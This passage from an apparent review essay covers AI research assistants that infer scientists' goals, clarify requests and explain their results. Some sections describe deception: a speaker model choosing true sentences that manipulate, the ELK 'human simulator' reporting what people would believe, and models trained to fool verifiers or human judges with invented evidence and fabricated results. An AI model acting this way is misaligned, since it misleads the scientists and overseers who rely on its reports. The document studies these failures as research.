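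### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built this kind of reasoning into a general framework, which later researchers mostly call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on.

At each step the world is in a state $s$, the human takes an action $a^H$ and the robot takes an action $a^R$. The next state depends, with some randomness, on all three. Both players receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the human's goal. The human knows $\theta$ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The best pair of strategies maximises

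$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the hydrologist's case, $\theta$ is one of the three goals and the last column of the table is the robot's belief about it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that some best pair of strategies needs only the current state and this belief. The robot can throw away the rest of the history.

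The robot learns what the human wants without coming to want the same things itself. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her some. Because the two share a reward, she has a reason to teach the robot what she wants, and it has a reason to learn.

Teaching changes what a person's actions mean. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human makes two office items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignores the robot, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot will infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands why will conclude that she has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. Two paperclips therefore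 signal a clear preference if she is teaching in this way, but could reflect even a slight one if she is ignoring the robot. As the paper points out, the robot's beliefs depend both on what she did and on her whole policy, meaning what she would do under each possible goal.

Earlier researchers had solved such games only for small worlds with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tackled one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In their game, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, and the team trained it by using those predictions to search through possible moves. In simulation, it built about 26 percent of the house, and the simulated builder needed 179 actions instead of 245.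 Real participants also needed fewer actions with its help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that solving an assistance game requires a human model, and they compared eight. Two assumed that people build almost as efficiently as possible and predicted real players badly. Models that learned from recordings of players did much better, and combining such a model with planning produced the best assistants. The recordings covered only 18 sessions with five people, so the assistant needed only a little information about people, all of it about how they place blocks.

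The Minecraft players also had an advantage that scientists often lack, because each could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint. The hydrologist may not decide what counts as a rare event until she has looked at the extreme readings, and until then the assistant has no fixed $\theta$ to find.

### Reading the project's own documents

Scientists leave plenty of evidence about their goals in meeting notes, slides and drafts. For *OMAKASE*, Siangliulue, Bragg and colleagues (2026) spent 15 months building three versions of an assistant that could use this evidence.

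The first version of the system relied on researchers to describe their interests in a shared file. For eight weeks, it emailed 28 participants papers to match. The team had started each file with the researcher's five latest publications, but several people deleted these because their interests had changed. Only half of the participants edited the file, and one called it "a hassle to go back and update the doc". Participants also wanted advice they could act on in their current projects, and found papers of general interest less useful.

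The later versions, called Omakase, therefore read documents that researchers already kept. A language model infers what stage the project has reached, which papers it relies on and which questions would be useful to answer now. It sends those questions to a deep research system and turns each report into short suggestions, such as a baseline to try or a hypothesis to revise. In the final version, the researcher can correct the inferred stage and the list of papers, and add her own questions. When ten researchers checked an early version, six said the inferred stage was correct and the other four said it was roughly right.

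To test whether the final version could follow a project as it changed, the team gave it a current and an old copy of a document from each of 11 researchers. The researchers rated the questions it produced without knowing which copy each had come from. Questions from the current copy scored 5.28 out of 7 for being relevant and a priority at the project's present stage, compared with 4.63 for questions from the old one.

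The team also compared Omakase's suggestions with the reports behind them. Ten researchers chose the two most promising sections of each report and rated everything out of 7.

| | Omakase's suggestions | Section expected to be most useful | Better of two sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the project | 5.87 | 5.22 | no significant difference |
| Right for the current stage | 5.50 | 4.88 | no significant difference |
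| Proposes something concrete to do | 6.01 | 4.15 | 4.75 |

These ratings are weak evidence that Omakase is good at inferring goals, because the reports answered questions that Omakase had already inferred. The suggestions added a way to apply the findings to a particular project. The comparison of current and old documents tests inference more directly, and it showed an advantage of 0.65 points among 11 people.

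Omakase also made mistakes that a colleague probably wouldn't. One researcher had briefly explored a topic and abandoned it, but Omakase treated it as still active. Another researcher was puzzled by some suggestions until she traced them to plans she had since cut from the document. Documents can record plans that people later drop, and someone who had been at the meetings would know which ones had been dropped.

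### Giving the user an agent of her own

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that models the user, whereas Omakase mainly models a project. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes, wants or intends. One agent writes the software. A second stores and summarises each past session, then combines the summaries into a profile of the user's preferences, coding style and way of communicating. The coding agent can consult the second agent when a request is unclear.

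For their main test, the team took 500 real software problems and replaced the descriptions with vague requests. A language model played the user, with access to the full description. It followed one of 15 profiles based on real developers, and the agents could consult 20 past sessions for each profile. Some of these users disliked long exchanges. They would answer only one question, or might refuse to answer if the agent asked too many at once. Using the language model Claude Sonnet 4, a standard coding agent solved 18.1 percent of the problems, while the pair of agents solved 59.7 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 13.5 and 57.4 percent, a similar gap.)

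A coding agent that searched the raw records of past sessions did worse than the pair with every language model the team tried. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also did worse than the standard agent, solving 14.4 percent of the problems against 18.7 percent. In a smaller trial on 100 problems, a single agent that handled both the code and the modelling of the user solved 27 percent. Summarising the user explicitly and giving that job to a separate agent therefore both seem to have helped.

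Success on these problems depended only on whether the code passed its tests. Knowing someone's preferences probably helped so much because the simulated user held the missing details, and an agent that knew how to talk to that user got more of them. In a second test, the requests were also vague, but every simulated user followed the same instructions and there were no past sessions. The second agent raised the success rate much less in that test, from 51.9 to 63.4 percent.

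Part of the larger gain may therefore come from skill at handling simulated users. Zhou and colleagues warn that such users can know too much and comply too readily. The subtitle of *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) states more bluntly that evaluating personalised deep research "needs real users".

Seventeen professional developers used ToM-SWE for their ordinary work for three weeks. The second agent made 174 suggestions, and the developers accepted 74.1 percent unchanged and 12.1 percent with changes. Typical suggestions were to add tests for a new function or to keep an edit small. The suggestions were much less successful when a request was extremely vague. The study had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone finished more or better work. Developers also lose little by accepting advice to keep an edit small, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the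 profile mattered.

Simulated users were also more often highly satisfied with the second agent despite its failure. With Claude Sonnet 4, this happened in 21.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.8 percent for the standard agent. Zhou's team read 44 of these cases and concluded that the simulated users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and that the agent hadn't misled them. That is reassuring, but approval still sometimes diverged from correctness, as Kumar and Garrabrant feared it would in a system that models people.

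Software is also an easier case than the science it stands in for. Each problem came with tests for the code, so someone had already decided what counted as success, whereas the hydrologist has no such test for whether data has been cleaned properly.

### Complete instructions or more questions

Perhaps the researcher should say exactly what she wants, since an assistant with a complete instruction has nothing to infer about her. Wen and colleagues found that their agents did better when the question was complete. For some problems, such as proving a precisely stated theorem, a short formal statement is enough.

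Most data analysis is hard to specify completely. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) cites a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers make a map as large as the empire it depicts. A text that settled every detail of a picture would likewise grow towards the size of the picture. In an analysis of river data, the complete instruction would be close to the finished code, leaving little to delegate. If a colleague wrote that instruction for the researcher, he would have to model what she wants in place of the assistant.

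Asking the researcher what she wants is more promising than guessing, and even a very simple system can do it. Scope, terminology and preferences accounted for 94 percent of the cases in which Wen's researchers had left something out. A form with a box for each would therefore prompt people for most of what they forget, without any user model. But they would have to fill it in every time, and Omakase's participants disliked that sort of work. They also may not know what to put in the terminology box.

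An assistant that wants to interrupt less has to know which questions are worth asking. Let $U(y)$ be the value of an outcome $y$ to the user, and $o$ her answer. The value of a question is then

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)],$$

the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus that of the best action now. For the hydrologist's request, this is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ before the assistant reads the note, well above the cost of 0.3. Afterwards it is about 0.26, just below the cost. To average over her possible answers, the assistant has to predict them, which again takes information about her or about people like her.

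*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that makes this calculation. It keeps several guesses about what the user intends, simulates how a user with each intention would answer, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six percentage points. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer. That seems right for research too. An assistant can draw a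 graph first and let the scientist correct it, but it should ask before using a week of computing time.

Many assistants ask too few questions. In Wen's tests, agents most often showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three models to ask for clarification whenever they were unsure which object a description referred to. The models often failed to recognise their own uncertainty or to ask a suitable question about it. More computation doesn't necessarily help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer questions when allowed to reason longer.

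Training a model to ask good questions does seem to help. Pranav and colleagues hid details from descriptions of images, had a small language model question a simulated user about them, and rewarded it for the share of details it recovered. They ran 456 sessions in which 76 people tried to reproduce a reference image. With the trained model, people matched the image better, answered fewer questions and took less time. The model had got better at predicting which missing details would matter to somebody. Asking questions can therefore reduce how much an assistant needs to know about a researcher in advance, but it still needs a model of people to choose good questions.

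### A list of goals or a model of a mind

An assistant could store what it learns about a researcher as a short list of goals that she can read and change. Or it could build a psychological model, with hypotheses about what she believes, feels and is trying to avoid. The two differ a great deal in how much they reveal about her and how easily anyone can check them.

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar list. Each goal gets an entry that answers up to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. The answer to "why" links the goal to a broader one, and "how" links it to smaller steps. The record separates goals the person has stated from those the system has only inferred, and keeps a history of changes. The hydrologist's entry, which she could correct in a few seconds, might be "remove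 faulty readings but keep real floods, for the paper on flood frequency; inferred from project notes, not confirmed".

Molinaro and colleagues report no experiment testing their proposal, and they acknowledge that it has difficulties. The system would have to infer a goal for the future from evidence that is mostly about the past. People also don't fully know their own goals. In one study the paper cites, people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. Exploratory research may also need goals that stay provisional. Molinaro and colleagues therefore want the system to suggest goals and the person to decide which ones count.

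In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) proposes that systems go further and form explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs, intentions and emotions. Her example is a robot that helps an elderly person with daily medication. The person hesitates and doesn't mention the pills. He may think he has taken them, he may have forgotten, or he may be avoiding the subject, and the robot should choose its words with all three possibilities in mind. A list of his preferences wouldn't help much with that. Gena has no experimental results yet, and she warns that such a system could intrude on privacy or become too confident about what people feel. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) found that tracking beliefs explicitly raises scores on theory-of-mind tests, but those tests are about characters in short stories.

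A record of a researcher's goals and working habits could account for all the results from the experiments with assistants, so they don't show that an assistant needs a psychological model to find out what a researcher wants. Omakase worked from the project's stage, its papers and its open questions. AssistanceZero predicted buildings and actions. ToM-SWE comes closest to using a psychological model, because its second agent also records the user's emotional states. But the suggestions that Zhou's team quotes are about tools, tests and coding style, and the team didn't test whether performance fell without the emotional information. In Wen's experiment, missing scope and terminology did more damage than missing preferences.

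Such a record is still a small user model. The language model that compiles it also needs a lot of general information about people to turn "keep the rare events" into an entry about sensor faults. The record limits what the assistant stores about the hydrologist and lets her check it, but it doesn't limit what the language model could infer about her.

There is also a scientific reason to keep some of her beliefs out of it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in political science, public health, psychology and biology that gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing prior beliefs. The agents tried different analyses and often reported opposite conclusions. An assistant that knew the hydrologist expected floods to be getting worse might come to favour analyses that supported her view. It needs to know that she wants to keep the floods when it cleans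 her data, but it doesn't need to know what she hopes they will show.

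## Explaining results to someone who must understand them

After the assistant cleans the hydrologist's data and runs the analysis, it still has to tell her what it found. A reliable check is enough if she only needs to know that the result is right. But she needs to understand the result if she has to build on it or notice when it stops applying, and what helps her understand it depends on what she already knows.

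### Right, checked and understood

A result is right if it is true, whether or not anyone knows that. It has been checked if it has gone through a procedure that would probably have exposed a mistake. A person who understands it can do things she couldn't do before, such as pick out the assumption that matters or adapt the argument to a neighbouring problem. Results often meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, the reviewers who accepted Sakana's embedding paper had checked it, but the two printed reviews don't mention the overlap between its training and test data.

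The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems concerned whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can, because a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI released a formal proof in Lean 4 along with the paper.

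Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The theorem and every step of its proof are written as code, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel doesn't use any information about what mathematicians find obvious or suspicious, so checking a formal proof doesn't require modeling people. However, someone must still check that the formal statement means what people intended.

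People who tried to read the proof got much less out of it. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quoted several mathematicians who believed the 166-page manuscript was correct. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the idea connects to anything else. He thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

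Those complaints are all about readers. A specialist might skip a step that takes a graduate student a week, so whether a step is routine depends on who is reading. The kernel requires every step and doesn't use a ranking of them.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been nearing a solution to the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using AI tools. He told NPR that OpenAI's paper was terribly written. He wasn't happy with the results he and Alpöge had rushed out either, but said their introduction at least had all the key ideas. He hoped that a deeper understanding of the equations would provide new tools for studying complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. An engineer gets very little of that from knowing only that solutions can break down.

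The mathematician Terence Tao had described the danger five days before OpenAI's announcement. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) recounts his thread. He imagined a company using enormous computing power to run the whole search privately, solving the problem but adding almost nothing to mathematics. In November, Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) that Buckmaster and Alpöge had released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions can blow up even without an outside force. That proof also has a version whose validity a computer can check, but people still have to work out what the proof teaches them.

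A reader may also get less from the computer's check than she expects. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in its written paper. An AI system that translates mathematical prose into Lean has to resolve the ambiguities in it. Hansen shows that doing this faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. Particular translations can still be faithful, and a mismatch doesn't undermine the formal theorem, because the kernel checked the code and not the prose. But a mathematician who works through all 166 pages may be studying an argument that no computer has verified. Translating an ambiguous sentence also requires working out what its author meant, which is the same difficulty raised by the request "clean up the outliers".

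### One result, two listeners

In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a mathematical account of how speakers choose their words, now known as the rational speech act model. It specifies where information about the listener affects that choice.

Suppose an assistant finds that a promising additive does nothing for the yield of a chemical reaction. The laboratory estimates yield from how much light of a certain wavelength the mixture absorbs, and the additive had distorted that measurement. A chemist and a statistician have both seen the exciting first graph, so each gives the truth only a 25 percent chance. The assistant can send one of two sentences, both true:

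- *Chemical:* "The additive breaks down into a compound that absorbs at the product's wavelength."
- *Statistical:* "The measurement error grows with the dose, and the corrected interval for the effect includes zero."

The model starts with a listener who takes sentences at face value. Let $P(w)$ be the probability she gives to a state of the world $w$ beforehand, and let $m(u, w)$ measure how well the sentence $u$ fits $w$, as she understands the words. In the simplest version $m$ is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, but it can also take values in between. After hearing $u$, she believes $w$ with probability

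$$L(w \mid u) = \frac{m(u, w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} m(u, w')\,P(w')}.$$

A speaker who knows that $w$ is true then chooses $u$ with probability

$$S(u \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln L(w \mid u) - c(u)]\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln L(w \mid u') - c(u')]\big)}.$$

Here $c(u)$ is the cost of the sentence, such as its length, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best one.

The chemist sees that the chemical sentence fits a useless additive (0.9) far better than a useful one (0.1), so her belief in the truth rises to $0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 0.75$. The statistician doesn't know how the laboratory measures yield, so the sentence fits both possibilities equally well for her and she learns nothing. The statistical sentence is as clear to her as the chemical one was to the chemist, but the chemist only partly follows it (0.6 against 0.4).

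| What the assistant sends | Chemist's belief in the truth | Statistician's belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chemical sentence | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Statistical sentence | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.75 |

If the sentences take equal effort and $\alpha = 2$, the assistant sends the chemist the chemical sentence 84 percent of the time and the statistician the statistical one 90 percent of the time. The result being explained and the available sentences are the same in both cases. The only difference is $m$, which describes what each woman can understand from the words.

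An assistant that doesn't know which of them is reading could send both sentences. That works well for two readers, but a text with something for every possible reader would be too long for any of them. In a conversation, the assistant needs to know less in advance because the statistician can ask what absorption has to do with yield, but its answer still has to suit her.

The full model adds a listener who thinks about why the speaker chose a sentence, so her belief becomes proportional to $S(u \mid w)\,P(w)$. The statistician might reason that a helpful colleague would hardly mention a breakdown product unless it spoiled the result. She can learn something this way even when she doesn't follow the chemistry, provided the speaker is trying to help.

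A speaker with other aims can use the same formula. Suppose the assistant wants the chemist to keep believing that the additive works, so $w$ now stands for that claim. She gives it a probability of 0.25 after the chemical sentence and 0.67 after the statistical one, so the assistant picks the statistical sentence 88 percent of the time. That sentence is true, but she can't do much with it. Only the belief that the speaker is aiming for has changed, which shows why Garrabrant thought an overseer would struggle to tell help from manipulation.

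### The honest reporter and the human simulator

Training can produce the wrong aim even if nobody intends it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary building to explain how this happens. The building, called the SmartVault, protects a diamond, and an AI system operates its locks and sensors. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good to them.

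Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The builders therefore add a reporter, which reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases, where people are confident of the answer.

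Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "inside the vault" or "out of the country". A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the footage, and answers with that.

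| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Safe | Safe | Safe | Equal scores |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Equal scores |
| A thief takes it in plain view, but the person overlooks this | Safe | Stolen | Safe | Simulator scores higher |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Safe | Stolen | Safe | None, because builders have no reliable label |

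The builders want the reporter for cases like the perfect fake, which training can't cover. If people answer all 1,000 training questions correctly, the translator and the simulator both get full marks. If people get 20 wrong, the translator matches only 980 of their answers while the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. More careful labelling can at most make their scores equal again.

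How easily each reporter can be learned may break the tie. A system that already predicts people for some other purpose has most of what it needs for a human simulator. If its own concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them could take a lot of extra work. Neither consideration favours honesty in a research assistant built on a language model.

The chemist's laboratory could have the same problem, with the breakdown product in place of the thief. A system might represent the true chemistry well enough to predict every instrument reading. But if its developers had trained it to explain only results chemists could confirm, it might still answer that the additive works, since a chemist would conclude that from the graph.

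The direct translator needs some information about people, because it has to use the categories they think in. The human simulator also needs information about how they reason from evidence, including their mistakes. So an honest explanation still requires a model of people, though a smaller one.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors worked, later offered prizes for ways to get a translator rather than a simulator. Its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator's answers should change with facts the footage doesn't show. A simulator could earn this reward by picking at random among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the footage.

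Christiano has also considered hiding information about people from the system, much as Kumar and Garrabrant suggested. A reporter that can't predict what people would say can't simulate them, and training might then produce honest answers. He found several difficulties with this.

Information about people tends to leak in, for example through the statement of a transit problem, and a simulator might be able to use it where an honest translator can't. The training answers also show the system how people describe the world, and a set large enough to train a reporter may be large enough for the system to work out how people reason. Christiano was also uneasy about any safety measure that relies on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at inference.

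It would also be hard to tell whether the hiding had worked. Developers could train a second model, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the first model's internal states, and penalise the first model whenever the adversary succeeded. But the adversary might learn the facts for itself. If developers limited its time or computing power to prevent this, the first model could keep the information in a form the adversary was too weak to find. In principle, developers could measure how much a system's internal state reveals about people by training it repeatedly in worlds with different people, but they have only one world to train it in.

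Christiano concluded that hiding information probably isn't a good solution, and that he would rather look for methods that work even when the system has a good human model. He kept hiding information as a last resort because it defeats some of the specific arguments for expecting a simulator. The problem arises only when people train a system to answer questions in their own terms. A science-only AI that outputs only measurements or formal proofs would avoid it, but someone else would have to explain its results.

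### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

In chess, people have extracted explanations from a system that has no model of humans. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts still had counterparts inside the program. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to translate its reasoning.

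The match between human concepts and a network's own doesn't always extend to its deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65 percent.

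In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They began with positions from its own games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero chose with sequences it had considered and rejected.

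A position produces a list of numbers inside the network. Call this list $z_t^{+}$ at step $t$ of the chosen sequence and $z_t^{-}$ at the same step of a rejected one. The team looked for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which $v \cdot z_t^{+}$ was higher than $v \cdot z_t^{-}$ all the way along. Such a vector picks out something that the chosen plan has more of. (Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.)

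Most of these vectors were useless for teaching, so the team first tested them on an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 percent of a concept's positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The team then kept only concepts they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

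Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took the lessons. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
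| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

This is a good test of understanding in one respect, because the grandmasters had to apply the ideas to positions they hadn't seen. But there were only four of them, and "solved" meant choosing AlphaZero's move. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for the student network by also testing the effect of training on random positions, which helped much less. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, and they describe the result as a proof of concept.

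In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept. Even so, the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, having learned to use an idea that nobody could put into words.

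So a system can help people understand something without having any information about them, but in this case the researchers supplied that information. They used grandmasters' games to discard ideas that players already knew, taught through puzzles because chess players are used to them, and chose players good enough to find the idea unaided. The same examples would probably teach a beginner nothing. A scientist also can't count on getting several examples of each idea. The readers of the Navier–Stokes proof had only one, and it was very long.

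### Rewarding clarity and rewarding approval

Developers can also train a system to explain itself clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues had a language model write solutions to school mathematics problems for a weaker model, the verifier, to judge. They also trained the writer to produce wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, so that the verifier would learn to resist them. The model trained for clarity solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for one trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner's team called this difference the legibility tax.

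Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. They trained the solver only to get correct answers, then trained the translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0 percent of the test problems right, and 56.9 percent were still right after translation. A single model trained by something like the older method got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

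The translations became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. Their translator learned what a small language model can check, and a chemist may need something else. Kirchner and colleagues did have people judge solutions, with limited time for each. As the models' training went on, people became more accurate at judging the honest solutions and less accurate at judging the deceptive ones.

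A faithful translator also passes on the solver's mistakes. About 43 percent of Kim and Lee's translations were tidy accounts of wrong answers, which are an improvement only if they make the errors easier to find. Their verifier could learn to find errors because the training problems came with correct answers, which a new research question lacks.

When developers don't have correct answers to train a model on, they often use human approval instead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that people accepted more wrong outputs from models after this kind of training. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, which they could run on their own tests.

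| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and the evidence it invented, including statistics, became more believable. Its wrong programs became harder to read, yet they often passed all the tests that the judges wrote. The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal states. Their method did little better than chance, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. This suggests that misleading explanations may be hard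 to catch by looking inside the system.

A later re-examination casts doubt on how much of this effect ordinary training would produce. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable during training. The reward model, which stood in for human judges, was never given the stories. The system therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward answers only for sounding right. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original team replied that they had designed the judge to have limited information.

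Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three setups with full stories, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it hadn't improved in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the stories accounted for most of the improvement. They didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on approval gives a system an incentive to mislead.

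The people in the 2024 experiment did accept more wrong answers, so the result still describes something that can happen. But it now looks like evidence about a system that couldn't find the truth and a judge who couldn't recognise it, and much weaker evidence about human feedback in general. Those conditions can easily arise in research, where an assistant may have to explain a dataset that is missing its crucial column to a scientist who only has time to read the explanation. Journal reviewers often can't check the explanation either, because they don't see the raw data.

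## Writing papers, persuading reviewers and choosing questions

Reviewers decide whether a conference or journal publishes a scientific paper, and other researchers decide whether to read it, cite it or build on it. Review scores and citation counts record some of these decisions, and developers have begun to train research assistants on both. A system trained this way learns to predict what the research community will approve, which only partly overlaps with good science.

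### Training against a simulated reviewer

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write machine-learning papers and another to review them. The reviewer learned from the reviews and scores of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Given a new paper, it writes several reviews, starting with the harshest, and averages their scores. The writer learned from 12,696 papers accepted by leading conferences.

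The team then used the reviewer's scores as the writer's reward. It collected the reference lists of 4,152 recent papers and had the writer produce three new papers from a list, which the reviewer scored. Training made the writer more likely to produce the highest-scoring paper and less likely to produce the lowest-scoring one. The updated writer then began another round.

For a reference list $x$, let $y_w$ be the paper with the highest score, $y_l$ the one with the lowest, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the writer would produce paper $y$. For each pair, training reduces

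$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better paper's score should exceed the other's. Dividing by the length $|y|$ stops a long paper from scoring lower merely because it has more words. A second term, which rewards the writer for giving the better paper a high probability, prevented repetitive text.

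To save time, the team had the writer invent its experimental results, so the reviewer never received evidence about whether a method worked. The writer could learn from this loop what a convincing experiment looks like, but not which experiments succeed.

Three experts who had reviewed for leading conferences later scored ten of the writer's papers and ten by The AI Scientist, the earlier version of Sakana's system.

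| Papers | Simulated reviewer's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, ordinary draft | 5.36 | not tested |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 drafts | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| Papers accepted by conferences | 5.69 | 6.4 |

(The two scores in a row don't always come from the same papers, and the human score for accepted papers comes from ICLR's own reviewers.)

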